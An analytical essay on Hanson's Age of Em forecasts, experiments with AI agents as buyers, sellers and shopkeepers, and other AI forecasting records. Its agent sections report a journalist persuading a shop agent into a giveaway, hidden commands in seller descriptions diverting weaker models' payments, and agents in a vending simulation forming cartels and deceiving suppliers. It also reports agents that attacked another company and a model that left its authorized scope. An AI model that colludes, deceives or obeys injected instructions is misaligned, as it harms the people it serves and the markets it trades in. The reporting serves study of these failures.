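Cities set the upper limit on em speed. People crowd into them because they benefit from meeting many others, and ems can meet without moving, by exchanging signals. A signal at the speed of light crosses a 30-kilometer city in a tenth of a millisecond. An em running a thousand times faster than a person would experience that delay as a tenth of a second, and one running ten thousand times faster would experience it as a second. So Hanson settles on about a thousand times human speed.

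The method is appealing because each step is ordinary. But the lower limit depends on Hanson's forecast that the economy will double every month. If it kept doubling every fifteen years, a career would fit into one doubling at about six times human speed, and the argument would allow any speed from six to a thousand times human. A check that Hanson relies on has the same weakness. He told Wright that he feels confident when different methods agree, and that three of them put the length of the em era at a few years or less. They are based on the number of times the economy doubles, how many thousand years of em experience he is willing to forecast, and when ems would develop other kinds of AI. All three give a short era largely because the economy and its workers run so fast, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

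### Who gets copied

Hanson wanted critics to judge him by how well he had applied standard theories to his assumptions. He asked Caplan to imagine tenured social scientists attempting the same task and to rank him among them. Caplan answered on Econlib (2016) that standard theories "are not enough to even get started". He argued that everything depends on which people get copied, and that no standard theory covers that. He put Hanson at the 20th percentile for accuracy and at the 99th, or even the 99.9th, for the number of forecasts.

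Caplan gave the low rating because he thought ems would be docile slaves. The rating is also a guess about professors who never attempted the task, so it is a better measure of his disagreement with Hanson than of accuracy.

His point about theory is stronger. Hanson relied on research into which workers are productive and what motivates them. Hanson recounts on Overcoming Bias that Caplan rejected this research because little of it covers slaves. Caplan thought most people, and so most legal systems, would not see ems as human at first, which would leave owners free to enslave them. He cited Stalin's nuclear scientists as an example of workers motivated by fear, though he granted that slaves under Stalin and Hitler were usually unproductive. Hanson replied that because the first scans would destroy the brain, either the people scanned must expect their copies to be treated well, or someone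 must kill them against their will.

That reply holds for the first volunteers, but not for their copies years later, when the originals are dead and someone else owns the files. Economists have a good theory of whom employers hire, but no comparable theory of whom an owner would copy if he could also delete, restart and retrain the worker, because nobody has been in that position. For ems, the dispute over who gets copied is "not yet testable". Developers of AI agents instead choose what to train a model to do, and Hanson's textbooks are of as little help with that choice.

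### Minds that employers could alter

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, accepted much more of the book but doubted that ems would stay human for long. In *Book Review*, Alexander (2016) started from Hanson's concession that engineers could make minor tweaks to ems. Hanson thought ems might accept one that suppressed sexual desire. Alexander pointed out that a high enough dose of an existing antidepressant already does this, and expected employers to use the software version almost immediately.

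He then went through other drugs. Stimulants help people concentrate, and their main drawbacks are addiction and damage to health. An em has no body to damage, and its owner could reload a saved copy if its mind went wrong. Engineers could also apply the drug's effect to only one part of the brain. Worse, they could let an employer switch a worker's reward centers on and off, a practice known as wireheading. Research would move quickly because scientists could test such changes on thousands of identical copies. Alexander expected this to produce workers who think only about the task in front of them. He accused Hanson of keeping ems lovable the way science fiction does, as when *Star Wars* put human pilots in its starfighters because audiences want to watch people.

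Hanson replied to the review in *Alexander on Age of Em*, arguing that most features of the human mind exist because they helped people compete. Workers who take breaks get more done, and this doesn't seem to depend much on motivation. A wandering mind finds problems and opportunities that a focused one misses. People who attend to colleagues and office politics often beat those who only do their tasks. He therefore expected owners to repair and reuse the human design instead of stripping it down. His example was Alexander, who holds a demanding job, writes constantly, and would probably not get more done on drugs that stopped his mind from wandering.

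A reader commenting on that post used Hanson's reasoning about competition to argue against him. Suppose a tweak lets an em do the same work with 10% less computing. In an economy where ems earn barely enough to keep running, that em and its copies could take over an industry, and the researchers who made the tweak could charge the copies 5% of their wages. With rewards that large, many people would look for tweaks, and they wouldn't need to understand the brain to find them.

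Experience with language models partly supports both arguments. Developers alter their models constantly, so Alexander was right that people would modify a copyable mind. But developers nearly always start from a network trained on human writing and adjust it, which resembles the repair and reuse Hanson described. No one can yet test how far owners could strip down an em before its work suffered.

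### Relying on other people's findings

The method is only as reliable as the findings it borrows, and one author can't know twenty fields well. The blogger Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, thought Hanson's summary of the research on slavery was "a bit too quick", with some statements wrong and others open to challenge.

Alexander found a similar problem in the book's case that other AI would come slowly. Hanson cited a 2011 study to support the claim that more research funding brings much less than proportionate progress, but Alexander found that the study covered government spending on agricultural research and its effect on crops. He also thought Hanson used expert opinion inconsistently. Hanson set aside published surveys of hundreds of AI researchers in favor of his own conversations, yet Alexander could find no sign that Hanson had asked any neuroscientist when brain emulation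 would arrive.

Hanson answered that the scenario's likelihood was a side topic, and that he claimed less expertise on it than on the scenario's consequences. That describes the book fairly, but it also means that his method gives no special insight into which technology comes first, the question he got most wrong.

Another reader, on Overcoming Bias, wondered how much of the psychology Hanson cited would replicate, and thought that ems would differ from living people far more than human cultures differ from each other. Hanson said that he had tried to stick to careful work and to label weak guesses as weak, and that the reader couldn't know how large the gap between ems and people was without applying standard theory. This reply is reasonable for ems, who would at least start out as people, but it would not help with AI agents.

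### Detail that sounds likely

Details make a story feel more believable, but each one is another thing that could be wrong. Musgrave (2016), in *Robin Hanson, The Age of Em [Review]* valued the book for showing what social science can contribute to understanding the future, but found its details "(amply) debatable". Alexander was struck by the two pages on how ems would swear.

Hanson's account of em working hours shows how the problem arises. He cites research finding that mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1% a minute and that rest restores it at about 1% a minute. An hour's work therefore lowers performance by 6%, which six minutes of rest restores, so breaks should take up about a tenth of the day and many tasks should last about an hour. The arithmetic is fine, but the conclusion also requires that the research is right, that the unusual people whom owners copy tire like everyone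 else, and that engineers leave tiredness alone. If each of these has an independent 80% chance, all three have a 51% chance. If there is also a one in ten chance that cheap ems arrive first, the forecast as a whole has about a 5% chance, though a reader absorbed in the em world is likely to have the 80% in mind.

Alexander quotes Hanson as expecting his analysis to inform at least 30% of future situations if his assumptions hold, and at least 10% whether they hold or not. Hanson also said he wanted the detail because a forecast that reads like a business casebook is less likely to drift into comic-book abstractions. That is a good reason to work through the particulars, but it doesn't make them more credible.

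Hanson also argued that people have foreseen distant societies before, citing the engineer John Watkins, who in 1900 described the world of a century later. Alexander checked all 28 of Watkins's predictions and judged that only eight were even somewhat correct. The misses included strawberries as large as apples and an alphabet without C, X and Q. Alexander traced the alphabet error to Watkins's assumption that people would drop whatever was inefficient. Hanson often reasons the same way, as when he expects ems to adopt the prediction markets he has long promoted. Competition does reduce waste, but inefficient conventions such as English spelling have persisted despite it.

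### Other technologies did not wait

Changing one technology at a time works best if the others advance slowly. But Hanson told Rutt that the em world would contain a huge amount of other software, and that this wouldn't greatly change his description as long as ems were best at a substantial share of jobs.

Since 2020, the technologies he treated as background have advanced faster than brain emulation. Artificial neural networks sped up work on emulation by doing much of the neuron tracing, and developers now use AI to write software for the chips that AI runs on. A forecaster who had changed only brain scanning, or only language models, would have missed these links.

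The premise that little else would change has therefore failed. This is a limited problem for conclusions that follow from copying alone, such as the fall in the price of a fixed level of ability, since these don't depend on which copyable worker comes first. It is a much bigger problem for forecasts in which ems are the best available workers for most jobs.

### Competition and restraint

In 1994, Hanson wrote that the main limits on copying uploads would be economic and political, and asked who would try to stop the copying and how hard. He advised people to accept uploads, or at worst tax them, rather than delay them. In his later book, he answered that question by assuming that "our social systems will mostly fail to prevent outcomes that many find lamentable" (quoted by Caplan on Econlib, 2016).

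He explained why to Wright. Nobody voted for farming or industry. Each came about because many people acted for local reasons. He expects the same for ems, since no one person decides that there should be a billion of them. He said he would be proved wrong if people learned to foresee such changes, decide together whether they want them, and carry out the decision.

Caplan thought far less than that would be enough, and that something as simple as zoning could hold back an economy that would otherwise double every month. Hanson could reply that ems would start wherever the rules were friendliest, but Caplan argued that even the friendliest governments have plenty of rules, especially for technologies that threaten people in power. Hanson answered the growth objection by appealing to economic models and to the two earlier jumps in growth, but we can't predict from either what a frightened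 government would do.

In 2026, a first test with AI agents, restraint did shape what companies built and sold. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). It later shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). In China, law had a direct effect. ByteDance and Alibaba prepared to withdraw humanlike custom agents before new rules took effect, according to the South China Morning Post in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (July 2026). Public alarm has also reached city politics, though with less effect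 on products so far. KSAT reported in October that New York's city council had heard warnings from AI company insiders.

Competition also created pressure to loosen AI safety measures that year. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reports that Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor. The European Union postponed its duties for high-risk AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). In September, six American technology companies signed a White House accord on safety controls, but it is voluntary.

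OpenAI's pauses are also weaker evidence of restraint than they look, because a company has selfish reasons not to sell a product that breaks into other companies' systems. Stronger evidence would be a pause that made a company lose its place in the market, or a binding agreement that rivals kept even though they stood to gain by breaking it.

By Hanson's own rule about rich and poor, the behavior of AI companies should depend on what their leaders want, because they can raise billions of dollars from investors and so are not near the edge of survival. He simplified by assuming both poor workers and light regulation, and neither assumption fits the companies that now decide how many AI agents to run. The assumption of light regulation does not describe AI in 2026, at least in China. The forecast that competition will eventually override restraint is "not yet testable", because nobody has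 kept up a costly restraint long enough to see whether it lasts.

### What an analyst of AI agents could keep

Some of Hanson's choices are about how to build a scenario and have nothing to do with minds. Others depend on workers being human, poor, or impossible to redesign.

| Choice | What it requires | Use for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Work out one scenario from a few stated assumptions | Nothing about minds | Carries over, if the analyst lets related technologies change too |
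| Let competition set the price of work | Several sellers of similar work | Carries over where there are several sellers |
| Predict behavior from what survival takes | Workers or owners close to ruin | Only after profits have shrunk |
| Apply research on fatigue, family and belief | Human minds | Does not carry over |
| Assume that unexplained habits continue | The same people or institutions | Suits companies and courts, not the agents |
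| Treat minds as nearly unalterable | Minds that nobody can retrain | Does not carry over |
| Describe the settled state | A transition that ends | Carries over, but nobody can check it yet |

An analyst using the rows that carry over can say much less about language-model agents than Hanson could about ems. He could write a chapter on em friendships because psychologists and sociologists have studied people for a century. No comparable research exists on how agents behave in large groups over long periods.

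Hanson himself tried to extend the method in a 2015 proposal to Open Philanthropy. He offered to spend three years predicting what would happen if human-level AI grew out of a steady accumulation of ordinary software, with many systems competing. He couldn't assume such software would have human psychology, so he needed other regularities to base predictions on. In the interview with Wright, he suggested looking at how today's software differs from human minds and asking which differences would last.

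Hanson's main example is that software rots. Programmers can start with a blank screen and connect new code to old wherever they like, but every connection makes the whole system harder to change, until replacing it takes less work than changing it. Evolution could not start over and had to fit each new ability into a brain of limited size, so Hanson expects human minds to be better organized and to last longer. Developers do replace language models within months, but mostly because a better model has appeared, not because the old one has become too tangled to change. His example may therefore suit the ordinary programs around a model better than the model itself.

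An analyst who keeps the economics but drops the psychology must also assume that agents respond to prices and payoffs roughly as they do in economic models. Experimenters can now test this assumption.

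## Whether AI agents behave as economic models expect

Economists learned most of what they know about wages, contracts and markets by studying people. Their findings apply to copyable workers only if those workers respond to prices, incentives and offers much as people do. Brain emulations would care what their copies earn, but an AI agent has no living expenses, so an analyst can't assume that it will respond to pay.

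People often treat three claims about agents as one:

- Agents answer survey questions and play simple games as people do.
- An agent with a goal, such as making money, pursues it consistently in a market.
- The firms that deploy agents behave as economic theory says.

Whether a model judges as people do, whether it trades sensibly, and whether its owner acts sensibly are separate questions. A model might judge the fairness of a price as an ordinary shopper would but sell its own goods at a loss, and the company that owns it might sensibly stop using it to run the shop.

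### Snow shovels and simulated shoppers

In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), Horton, Filippas and Manning proposed using language models the way economists use *Homo economicus*, the rational person assumed in their theories. A researcher gives the model money, information and preferences, describes a situation and records what it chooses. They call this simulated person *Homo silicus* and expect it to resemble real people because the training text is full of people discussing what to buy and how to bargain.

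In one experiment, Horton and colleagues extended a 1986 survey by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, in which about 82% of people said it was unfair or very unfair for a hardware store to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm. Horton's team asked GPT-4 the same question, but told it to take one of six political positions, from socialist to libertarian, and varied the new price from $16 to $100. They collected 100 answers for each of the 24 combinations of position and price. Left-wing characters always objected to the $20 price, conservative and libertarian ones were more tolerant, and bigger increases drew more objections.

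Because GPT-4 may have learned about the original study in training, the researchers repeated the question in ten languages, with other goods (such as bread before a holiday), and in versions meant to produce different answers. The pattern held. But in about half of the 24 combinations, all 100 answers were identical, and a hundred real conservatives would surely disagree more. Simulations of particular individuals also vary too little.

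Another experiment, in which one player decides how to divide money, matters more for an economy of agents. Models chose equal shares when researchers told them to care about equality, and chose selfishly when told to be selfish. Without these instructions, some models picked the largest total payoff and others tended to be selfish. People bring their own preferences to such a game, while a model's choice depends on its instructions and on which company trained it. Economists therefore can't measure the preferences of AI agents in general, as they might measure the typical attitudes of a population.

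Horton and colleagues describe their method as closer to building a theory than to collecting evidence, and say that experiments with real people must confirm its results. The method seems useful for building theory, but it gives much weaker grounds for predicting what an agent will do with real money.

### Bargaining with other people's agents

If every buyer and seller used the same capable agent and wanted the same thing, one might expect similar deals. Imas, Lee and Misra tested this in *Agentic Interactions* with negotiations over a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so any price in between left both better off. At $20,000, each side would gain $2,000.

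Each participant wrote one set of instructions for a buying agent and another for a selling agent, and could run practice negotiations as often as they liked. The agents then bargained with other participants' agents. Participants' bonuses rose with their agents' gains, so everyone had the same goal. In a comparison group, people negotiated with each other under the same conditions.

The agents' results varied at least as much as the people's. Participants' measured traits explained about 17% of the variation, and the wording of the instructions they gave their agents explained about 63%. *Agentic Interactions* (2026) reports that a participant's gender and personality helped predict the outcome even though the agents had no information about either. Some of these effects were reversed in negotiations between people.

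People followed a norm of splitting the difference when they bargained. Their most common result was an even split, according to *Agentic Interactions* (Bronevetsky, 2026), a set of notes on a talk by Imas. In the Empiricrafting podcast *Demand Collapse, Bargaining with Machines, and Behavioral AI Economics*, Imas said that agents split the difference when their instructions called for it but otherwise didn't follow the norm.

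Agents and people can also gain similar totals by bargaining differently, so comparing only the totals can mislead forecasters. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) introduced a game in which players trade colored chips. Qian and Zhu (2026) report that 216 people playing among themselves gained about as much in total as several language models playing among themselves. The models made cautious, generous offers that other models usually accepted, while people proposed fair trades that others refused more often. Simple statistical agents gained the most by making aggressive offers, although the other side often refused.

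Anthropic's experiments with real goods point to a different source of variation. In *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees in December 2025 about what they wanted to buy and sell, then negotiated for them in an online market where people could not intervene. In the version where participants exchanged the goods, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two parallel versions, each participant had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5.

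| | Used-car negotiations | Project Deal |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | One imaginary car | Employees' own belongings |
| Source of the instructions | Participants wrote and tested them | An interview of under ten minutes |
| Effect of the instructions | Wording explained about 63% of the variation | Telling an agent to be aggressive made no significant difference |
| Effect of a better model | Small | Sellers got $2.68 more per item and buyers paid $2.45 less |

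The median item in Project Deal sold for $12, so those price differences are large. The two studies conflict less than the table suggests, because a full page of tested strategy can change an agent's behavior far more than a request to be tough, and Anthropic compared its largest model with its smallest. Anthropic also sells the better model, so an independent replication would be useful. But Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), in which employees' agents traded books, again found that the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

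Andrey Fradkin, one of the podcast's hosts, objected that people will eventually hand bargaining to specialist agents, so the wording of a personal request will matter less. Imas agreed, saying that the car study showed only that wording can matter and that designers who know this can compensate for it.

### Taking the first offer

Negotiation is only one stage of buying something. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which agents also search for sellers, question them and pay. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, such as Mexican restaurants. A customer's gain from a purchase is

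U = V × F − P

Here P is the price, and V is what the customer would pay to have the whole request met. F is 1 if the order includes every dish and feature the customer asked for, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the order normally costs $10 and V is $20. A customer who pays $10 for an order that meets the whole request gains $10, but one who pays $8 at a restaurant without the outdoor seating they wanted loses $8.

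When the software showed each buying agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total gain. When agents had to search for themselves, the leading models still did better than a shopper who simply picks the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes.

The AI agents made worse choices when they saw longer lists of search results. Going from three results to a hundred cut customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see. In textbook theory, more options can't hurt a shopper who is free to ignore the extra ones.

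The agents also strongly favored the first offer they received. They accepted the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and market, and almost never accepted the third. Economists do expect shoppers to stop looking when another quote is unlikely to save enough to be worth getting. But an agent can get another quote with very little effort, and Bansal and colleagues had instructed theirs to find the lowest price.

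Hanson's price argument assumes that a seller who charges less wins customers. That may not hold if buying agents accept the first tolerable offer. If one restaurant charges $9 and another charges $12 for the same meal, the second can keep its price and invest in answering faster. Prices would then stay above cost even with many sellers.

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether sellers could mislead the agents by putting fake awards, invented reviews and hidden commands into some business descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but hidden commands often led the weaker models to send all their payments to the dishonest seller. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well trade better. In Project Swap, in September 2026, Anthropic found that its agents traded well and that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people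 they represented. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of books agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing.

### A shop run by Claude

An agent running a business must keep to its goal for weeks while customers try to persuade it to give up money. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let a version of Claude called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius chose the stock and set the prices, while people placed the orders. Vedomosti's *Нейросеть за прилавком* (2026) describes how employees persuaded Claudius that office workers needed tungsten cubes, which it bought in bulk and sold below cost. Anthropic concluded it would not hire Claudius to run an office shop.

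In a second phase, Anthropic used newer models and added a manager agent. HackerNoon's *We Let an AI Run a Business* reports that the manager cut discounts by 80% but tripled refunds, and approved lenient treatment of customers eight times as often as it refused. Procedures helped more than the manager did. When Claudius had to check costs before quoting a price, its prices rose and its promises became more realistic.

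A trial in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom shows how much an AI agent's behavior can depend on its setting. Globes' *זה מה שקרה כשסוכן AI מונה לנהל את מכונת החטיפים במשרד* reproduces an account by the journalist who stocked the shelves. Claudius, the agent running the office vending machine, followed its rules while only a handful of employees could message it, but then the newspaper let in nearly 70 journalists. One of them exchanged more than 140 messages with Claudius to convince it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a free giveaway. Within days it had given away almost everything, including a PlayStation 5, and lost more than $1,000. A profit-maximizing shopkeeper would have ignored the messages, because they didn't change what the goods cost or what customers would pay.

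Agents have done much better in simulations. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has a model run a simulated vending business for a year and scores it by its final bank balance. Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. By September, Claude Opus 5 averaged about $11,200 and GPT-6 Astra about $15,500.

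The higher profits came with behavior that competition is supposed to prevent. In a version where several agents run machines at the same location, Opus 4.6 organized a price-fixing agreement that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also sent rivals to expensive suppliers. Miranda (2026) reports in *Una IA gestionó un negocio sin supervisión humana y eligió mentir, amenazar* that Opus 5 also formed cartels and deceived suppliers and other agents to make more money. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) also found collusion among Claude agents, as well as failures to coordinate when no agent was in charge.

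This fits economic theory better than it seems to. Economic models say that a few sellers who meet repeatedly may keep prices high, because each knows that undercutting the others will start a price war. The claim that copies push prices down to cost has always depended on sellers not colluding. An agent that pursues profit more consistently than Claudius did could be more likely to collude.

### Workers who keep no wages

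Much of the economics of employment starts from a conflict of interest. Workers dislike effort and employers can't watch everything, so employers tie pay to results. In a simple version, the worker chooses the effort e that maximizes

w(e) − c(e)

where w is pay and c is what the effort costs the worker. Neither term fits an AI agent. It doesn't keep the pay, and its owner pays for the extra computation when it works harder. The owner can usually set the effort directly, as Bansal and colleagues did when they ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.

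Offers of money can still affect a model as text in its prompt. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School tested this in 2025 by promising models tips or threatening them. Neither tips nor threats generally made a significant difference to the models' accuracy on difficult exam questions.

The employer's problem therefore changes from motivating a worker to describing the job. Imas and colleagues treat a prompt as an incomplete contract, because nobody can write instructions for every situation. When a situation isn't covered, the agent acts on whatever its training favored, which its owner can't inspect. They call this danger "specification hazard". Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, add that an agent may also serve "shadow principals", such as its developer, a platform or an advertiser.

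How agents are treated can change what they write about their work. Imas, Andy Hall and Jeremy Nguyen gave some agents tedious tasks and curt demands to do them again, and gave others pleasant work and good feedback. The treatment affected the agents' stated views on whether the system was legitimate and how to share resources. Some left notes about the bad treatment for later sessions. Imas doubts that these attitudes go deep, because the experiment didn't alter any weights and a different prompt could probably reverse the attitudes. The result is also weak evidence about effort, because agents that express a grievance don't necessarily work less.

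Economists usually infer what people want from what they choose, assuming that they understand the choice. Imas said he finds it hard to separate beliefs from preferences in language models at all. Claudius, for instance, may have sold tungsten cubes at a loss because its training favored pleasing customers, or because it didn't know what they had cost. According to Vedomosti, its first inventory system gave it no way to look that up.

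### Whether competition makes up for bad agents

Some economists have long argued that markets don't need rational participants, because firms that price below cost run out of money and the survivors look as if they had calculated correctly. Owners of AI agents can select much faster, since they can drop a losing setup at once and copy a profitable one. Anthropic's verdict on Claudius, and the procedures it added afterward, are what economists would expect from a firm with an unprofitable worker.

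On this view, an agent's odd habits matter little as long as the owners of agents compete. The fall in the price of AI work supports this view, because the companies selling that work drove the price down whether or not their models could run a shop.

But owners can correct only the mistakes they notice. A shop owner can see losses in the bank balance, while a shopper whose agent takes the first offer never learns that a cheaper one would have arrived a minute later. In the mixed runs of Project Deal, a weak agent buying from a strong one paid $24.18 on average, against $18.63 when both sides had the strong model. Yet participants rated deals by the two models as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had the strong model in one mixed run and the weak one in the other, 11 preferred the weak one's results.

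Owners may also want their agents to act on preferences that differ from those economists would infer from the owners' own behavior. In a study that Imas described while it was still running, people programmed agents to choose for them and gave the agents the preferences they themselves wished they had. If that result holds up, agents could spend differently from people even when they follow their instructions exactly.

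Competition also favors whatever makes money, including price-fixing. The usual remedy is entry by new sellers, who can undercut a vending-machine cartel that charges $3 for water. The reported simulations use a fixed group of competing machines, so they can't show how long such a cartel would last.

In these trials, agents did not respond to payoffs as economic models expect. This was clearest for the older models that lost money to persuasion and took the first offer. The claim that competition among owners will restore textbook results cannot yet be tested for markets where agents both buy and sell, because no such market has run for long with real money and free entry.

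## How other forecasting methods did over the same years

Between them, the emulation forecasts received all four verdicts. Whether that is a good record depends on how well similar forecasts did. Since 2013, other forecasters have tried to predict which jobs machines would take, when AI would match people, and what the next few years would look like.

### Which work machines would take

In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of jobs were exposed to advances in machine learning and robotics. They assessed occupations one at a time, expecting machines to struggle with creative and social tasks and with manual work in unpredictable surroundings. They rated telemarketers and fashion models as high risk, and journalists, scientists, software engineers, art directors and architects as low risk.

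A decade later, Frey and Osborne asked in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* whether they had underestimated what machines would soon do. They still expected people to keep doing in-person work, since language models have no bodies, and expected travel agents and call-center operators to disappear. They conceded much more about writing and conversation. In 2013 they had noted that a computer could in principle make a subtle joke if it had a large database of human jokes and a way to score its own attempts, and developers now have both.

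Frey and Osborne rated software engineers at low risk of automation. They were wrong about what machines could do, though most software engineers still have jobs. Nineteen years earlier, Hanson had ranked programmers as less safe than janitors. He got the order right because he asked what a mind without a body could do, while Frey and Osborne asked what engineers of their own time knew how to automate. Frey and Osborne also expected unstructured manual work to stay hard to automate, and it has.

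Frey and Osborne also said that the safe jobs were safe only "in the absence of major leaps". Language models arguably were such a leap, so they could say, as Hanson could, that their condition wasn't met. But their condition could excuse almost any wrong forecast, because it doesn't describe a particular event as Hanson's does.

Parts of their 2023 reassessment also look wrong now. When GPT-4 was already on sale, they wrote that the limit of such systems "may not be too far from current models", and they doubted that developers would devote much more computing to training. Since then, models have gone from software tasks of a few minutes to tasks of many hours, and technology companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on computing for AI.

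The engineer Eric Drexler made a more abstract forecast in *Reframing Superintelligence*, which the Future of Humanity Institute published in January 2019, a month before OpenAI's paper on GPT-2. He thought of general intelligence as a property of a flexible system of AI services that do tasks for people, including AI research, rather than of a single agent with its own goals. He judged in his own review, *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years*, that this picture fitted reality "quite well", even though the technology had diverged far from anything he had anticipated.

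That grade is generous, because a picture this abstract is hard to contradict. The part about research services has held up, since AI companies now give AI many well-defined research tasks. But some readers thought Drexler expected a separately trained system for each kind of task, and if he did, he was wrong about that. Hanson made much the same mistake about separate software tools.

### When AI would match people

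Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, usually called "biological anchors", is the best-known attempt to calculate a date. Alexander's early explanation of it, *Biological Anchors*, sets out the steps. Cotra estimated how much computation a human brain does, then how much it would take to train a neural network that does as much. She then allowed for better algorithms, which need less computation for the same result.

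Training GPT-3 had taken about 10^23 calculations. She estimated how many human-level AI would need by averaging several guesses based on biology. One was the total calculation done by all the animal brains in evolutionary history, about 10^45, nearly all of it by nematode worms. She then estimated when developers could afford the average, and her median date was in the 2050s.

In 2026 Alexander revisited the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, drawing on John Crox's check of Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of it. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective computing, the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it, to grow 3.6-fold a year. Epoch AI later put the growth at 10.7-fold a year.

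That error makes a difference of about ten years. Alexander puts the gap between GPT-3 and human-level AI in Cotra's model at about twelve orders of magnitude. Closing it would take 22 years, until 2042, at growth of 3.6-fold a year, and less than 12 years, until 2032, at 10.7-fold. Davidson's full model, which also lets AI speed up AI research, gave 2043 with his own numbers and 2030 with Epoch AI's.

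Most of the error came from underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. Cotra and Davidson assumed about 1.3-fold a year, and the later estimate is 3-fold. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image-recognition programs, in which the computing needed to reach a fixed score halved every sixteen months, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. She lowered that rate because she thought researchers could improve faster on a narrow test than on general ability. Later research suggested that progress on the image test had instead been slower, because the test had become easy and left little room for improvement. Cotra said she had spent the least time on this part. A critic who writes as Nostalgebraist had pointed out, while making a different complaint, that it rested on a single paper.

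Cotra's claim that more computing would drive AI progress has held, for the reason she gave. Her estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress has proved wrong. Her date for human-level AI is "not yet testable", because human-level AI has not arrived. Alexander calls the date twenty years too late, but he is comparing it with newer forecasts, which could also be wrong.

Yudkowsky had objected that biology can't reveal how much computing AI needs, and that someone would find a new approach well before the 2050s. Alexander credits him with expecting earlier dates but says that no new approach has appeared. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that models trained to reason at length before answering are the kind of change he meant.

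A simpler method is to ask researchers for a date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and people checked, compares two large surveys. In 2022, the median researcher gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. A year later, the median date was 2047. For the full automation of labor, the median date moved from 2164 to 2116.

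The 2023 answers are hard to reconcile. Machines that do every task better than people could presumably do every job, yet the two medians are 69 years apart. Employers would need time to adopt such machines, but seven decades is a long time for that. The wording of the question probably explains much of the gap.

These dates are also "not yet testable". Still, the median moved 13 years in one year, which suggests that the 2022 respondents hadn't expected the progress that followed. Even their dates were far earlier than those from Hanson's own survey, which was based on a handful of conversations and implied a wait of centuries.

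### What the next few years would look like

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story. He guessed the most plausible events of the next year, treated that guess as true, and continued from there. Collier (2026) went through the story with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

He expected training runs costing over $100 million and enough revenue to pay for them by 2023, and both happened. For 2025 he expected developers to care less about making models bigger and more about running them for longer in "bureaucracies", in which some copies of a model call on others and check their work. That is close to how AI agents now work. He also predicted American restrictions on chip sales to China, though he expected them in 2024 and they came in 2022. He expected the age of the AI assistant to begin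 in 2026.

Kokotajlo's wrong predictions were as specific as his correct ones. He thought the chip shortage would ease in 2024, but it got worse. He expected developers to produce agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used problems in mathematics, programming and web research. His biggest miss was expecting AI propaganda and censorship to divide Americans into groups with separate technology. He told Collier that he had "basically missed this", though he thinks the effect of AI on opinion may be larger than anyone can measure.

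His forecasts of AI agents held, and he got the technology largely right over five years. But he was badly wrong about society over the same period, including in his forecast of separate political internets. That gives reason to doubt anyone's account of how people will live in a century.

In 2025 Kokotajlo and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming and then, during 2027, becomes far more capable than people. Early in 2026 they checked its numerical predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had described. Other ways of averaging gave 58% to 84%, partly because nearly half of the 15 predictions were about computing. At 65%, the changes the scenario placed in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and the group thought a slowdown in computing and hiring would push them back to between mid-2028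 and mid-2030. The group's own estimates of when such AI would arrive also moved later during 2025.

They had also forecast that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but found that it was two months ahead at most. That favors Hanson's side of the argument about whether gains spread. Progress in 2025 did not match the pace they forecast, and the rest of the scenario is "not yet testable". It should be much easier to judge within four years, unlike most forecasts in this field.

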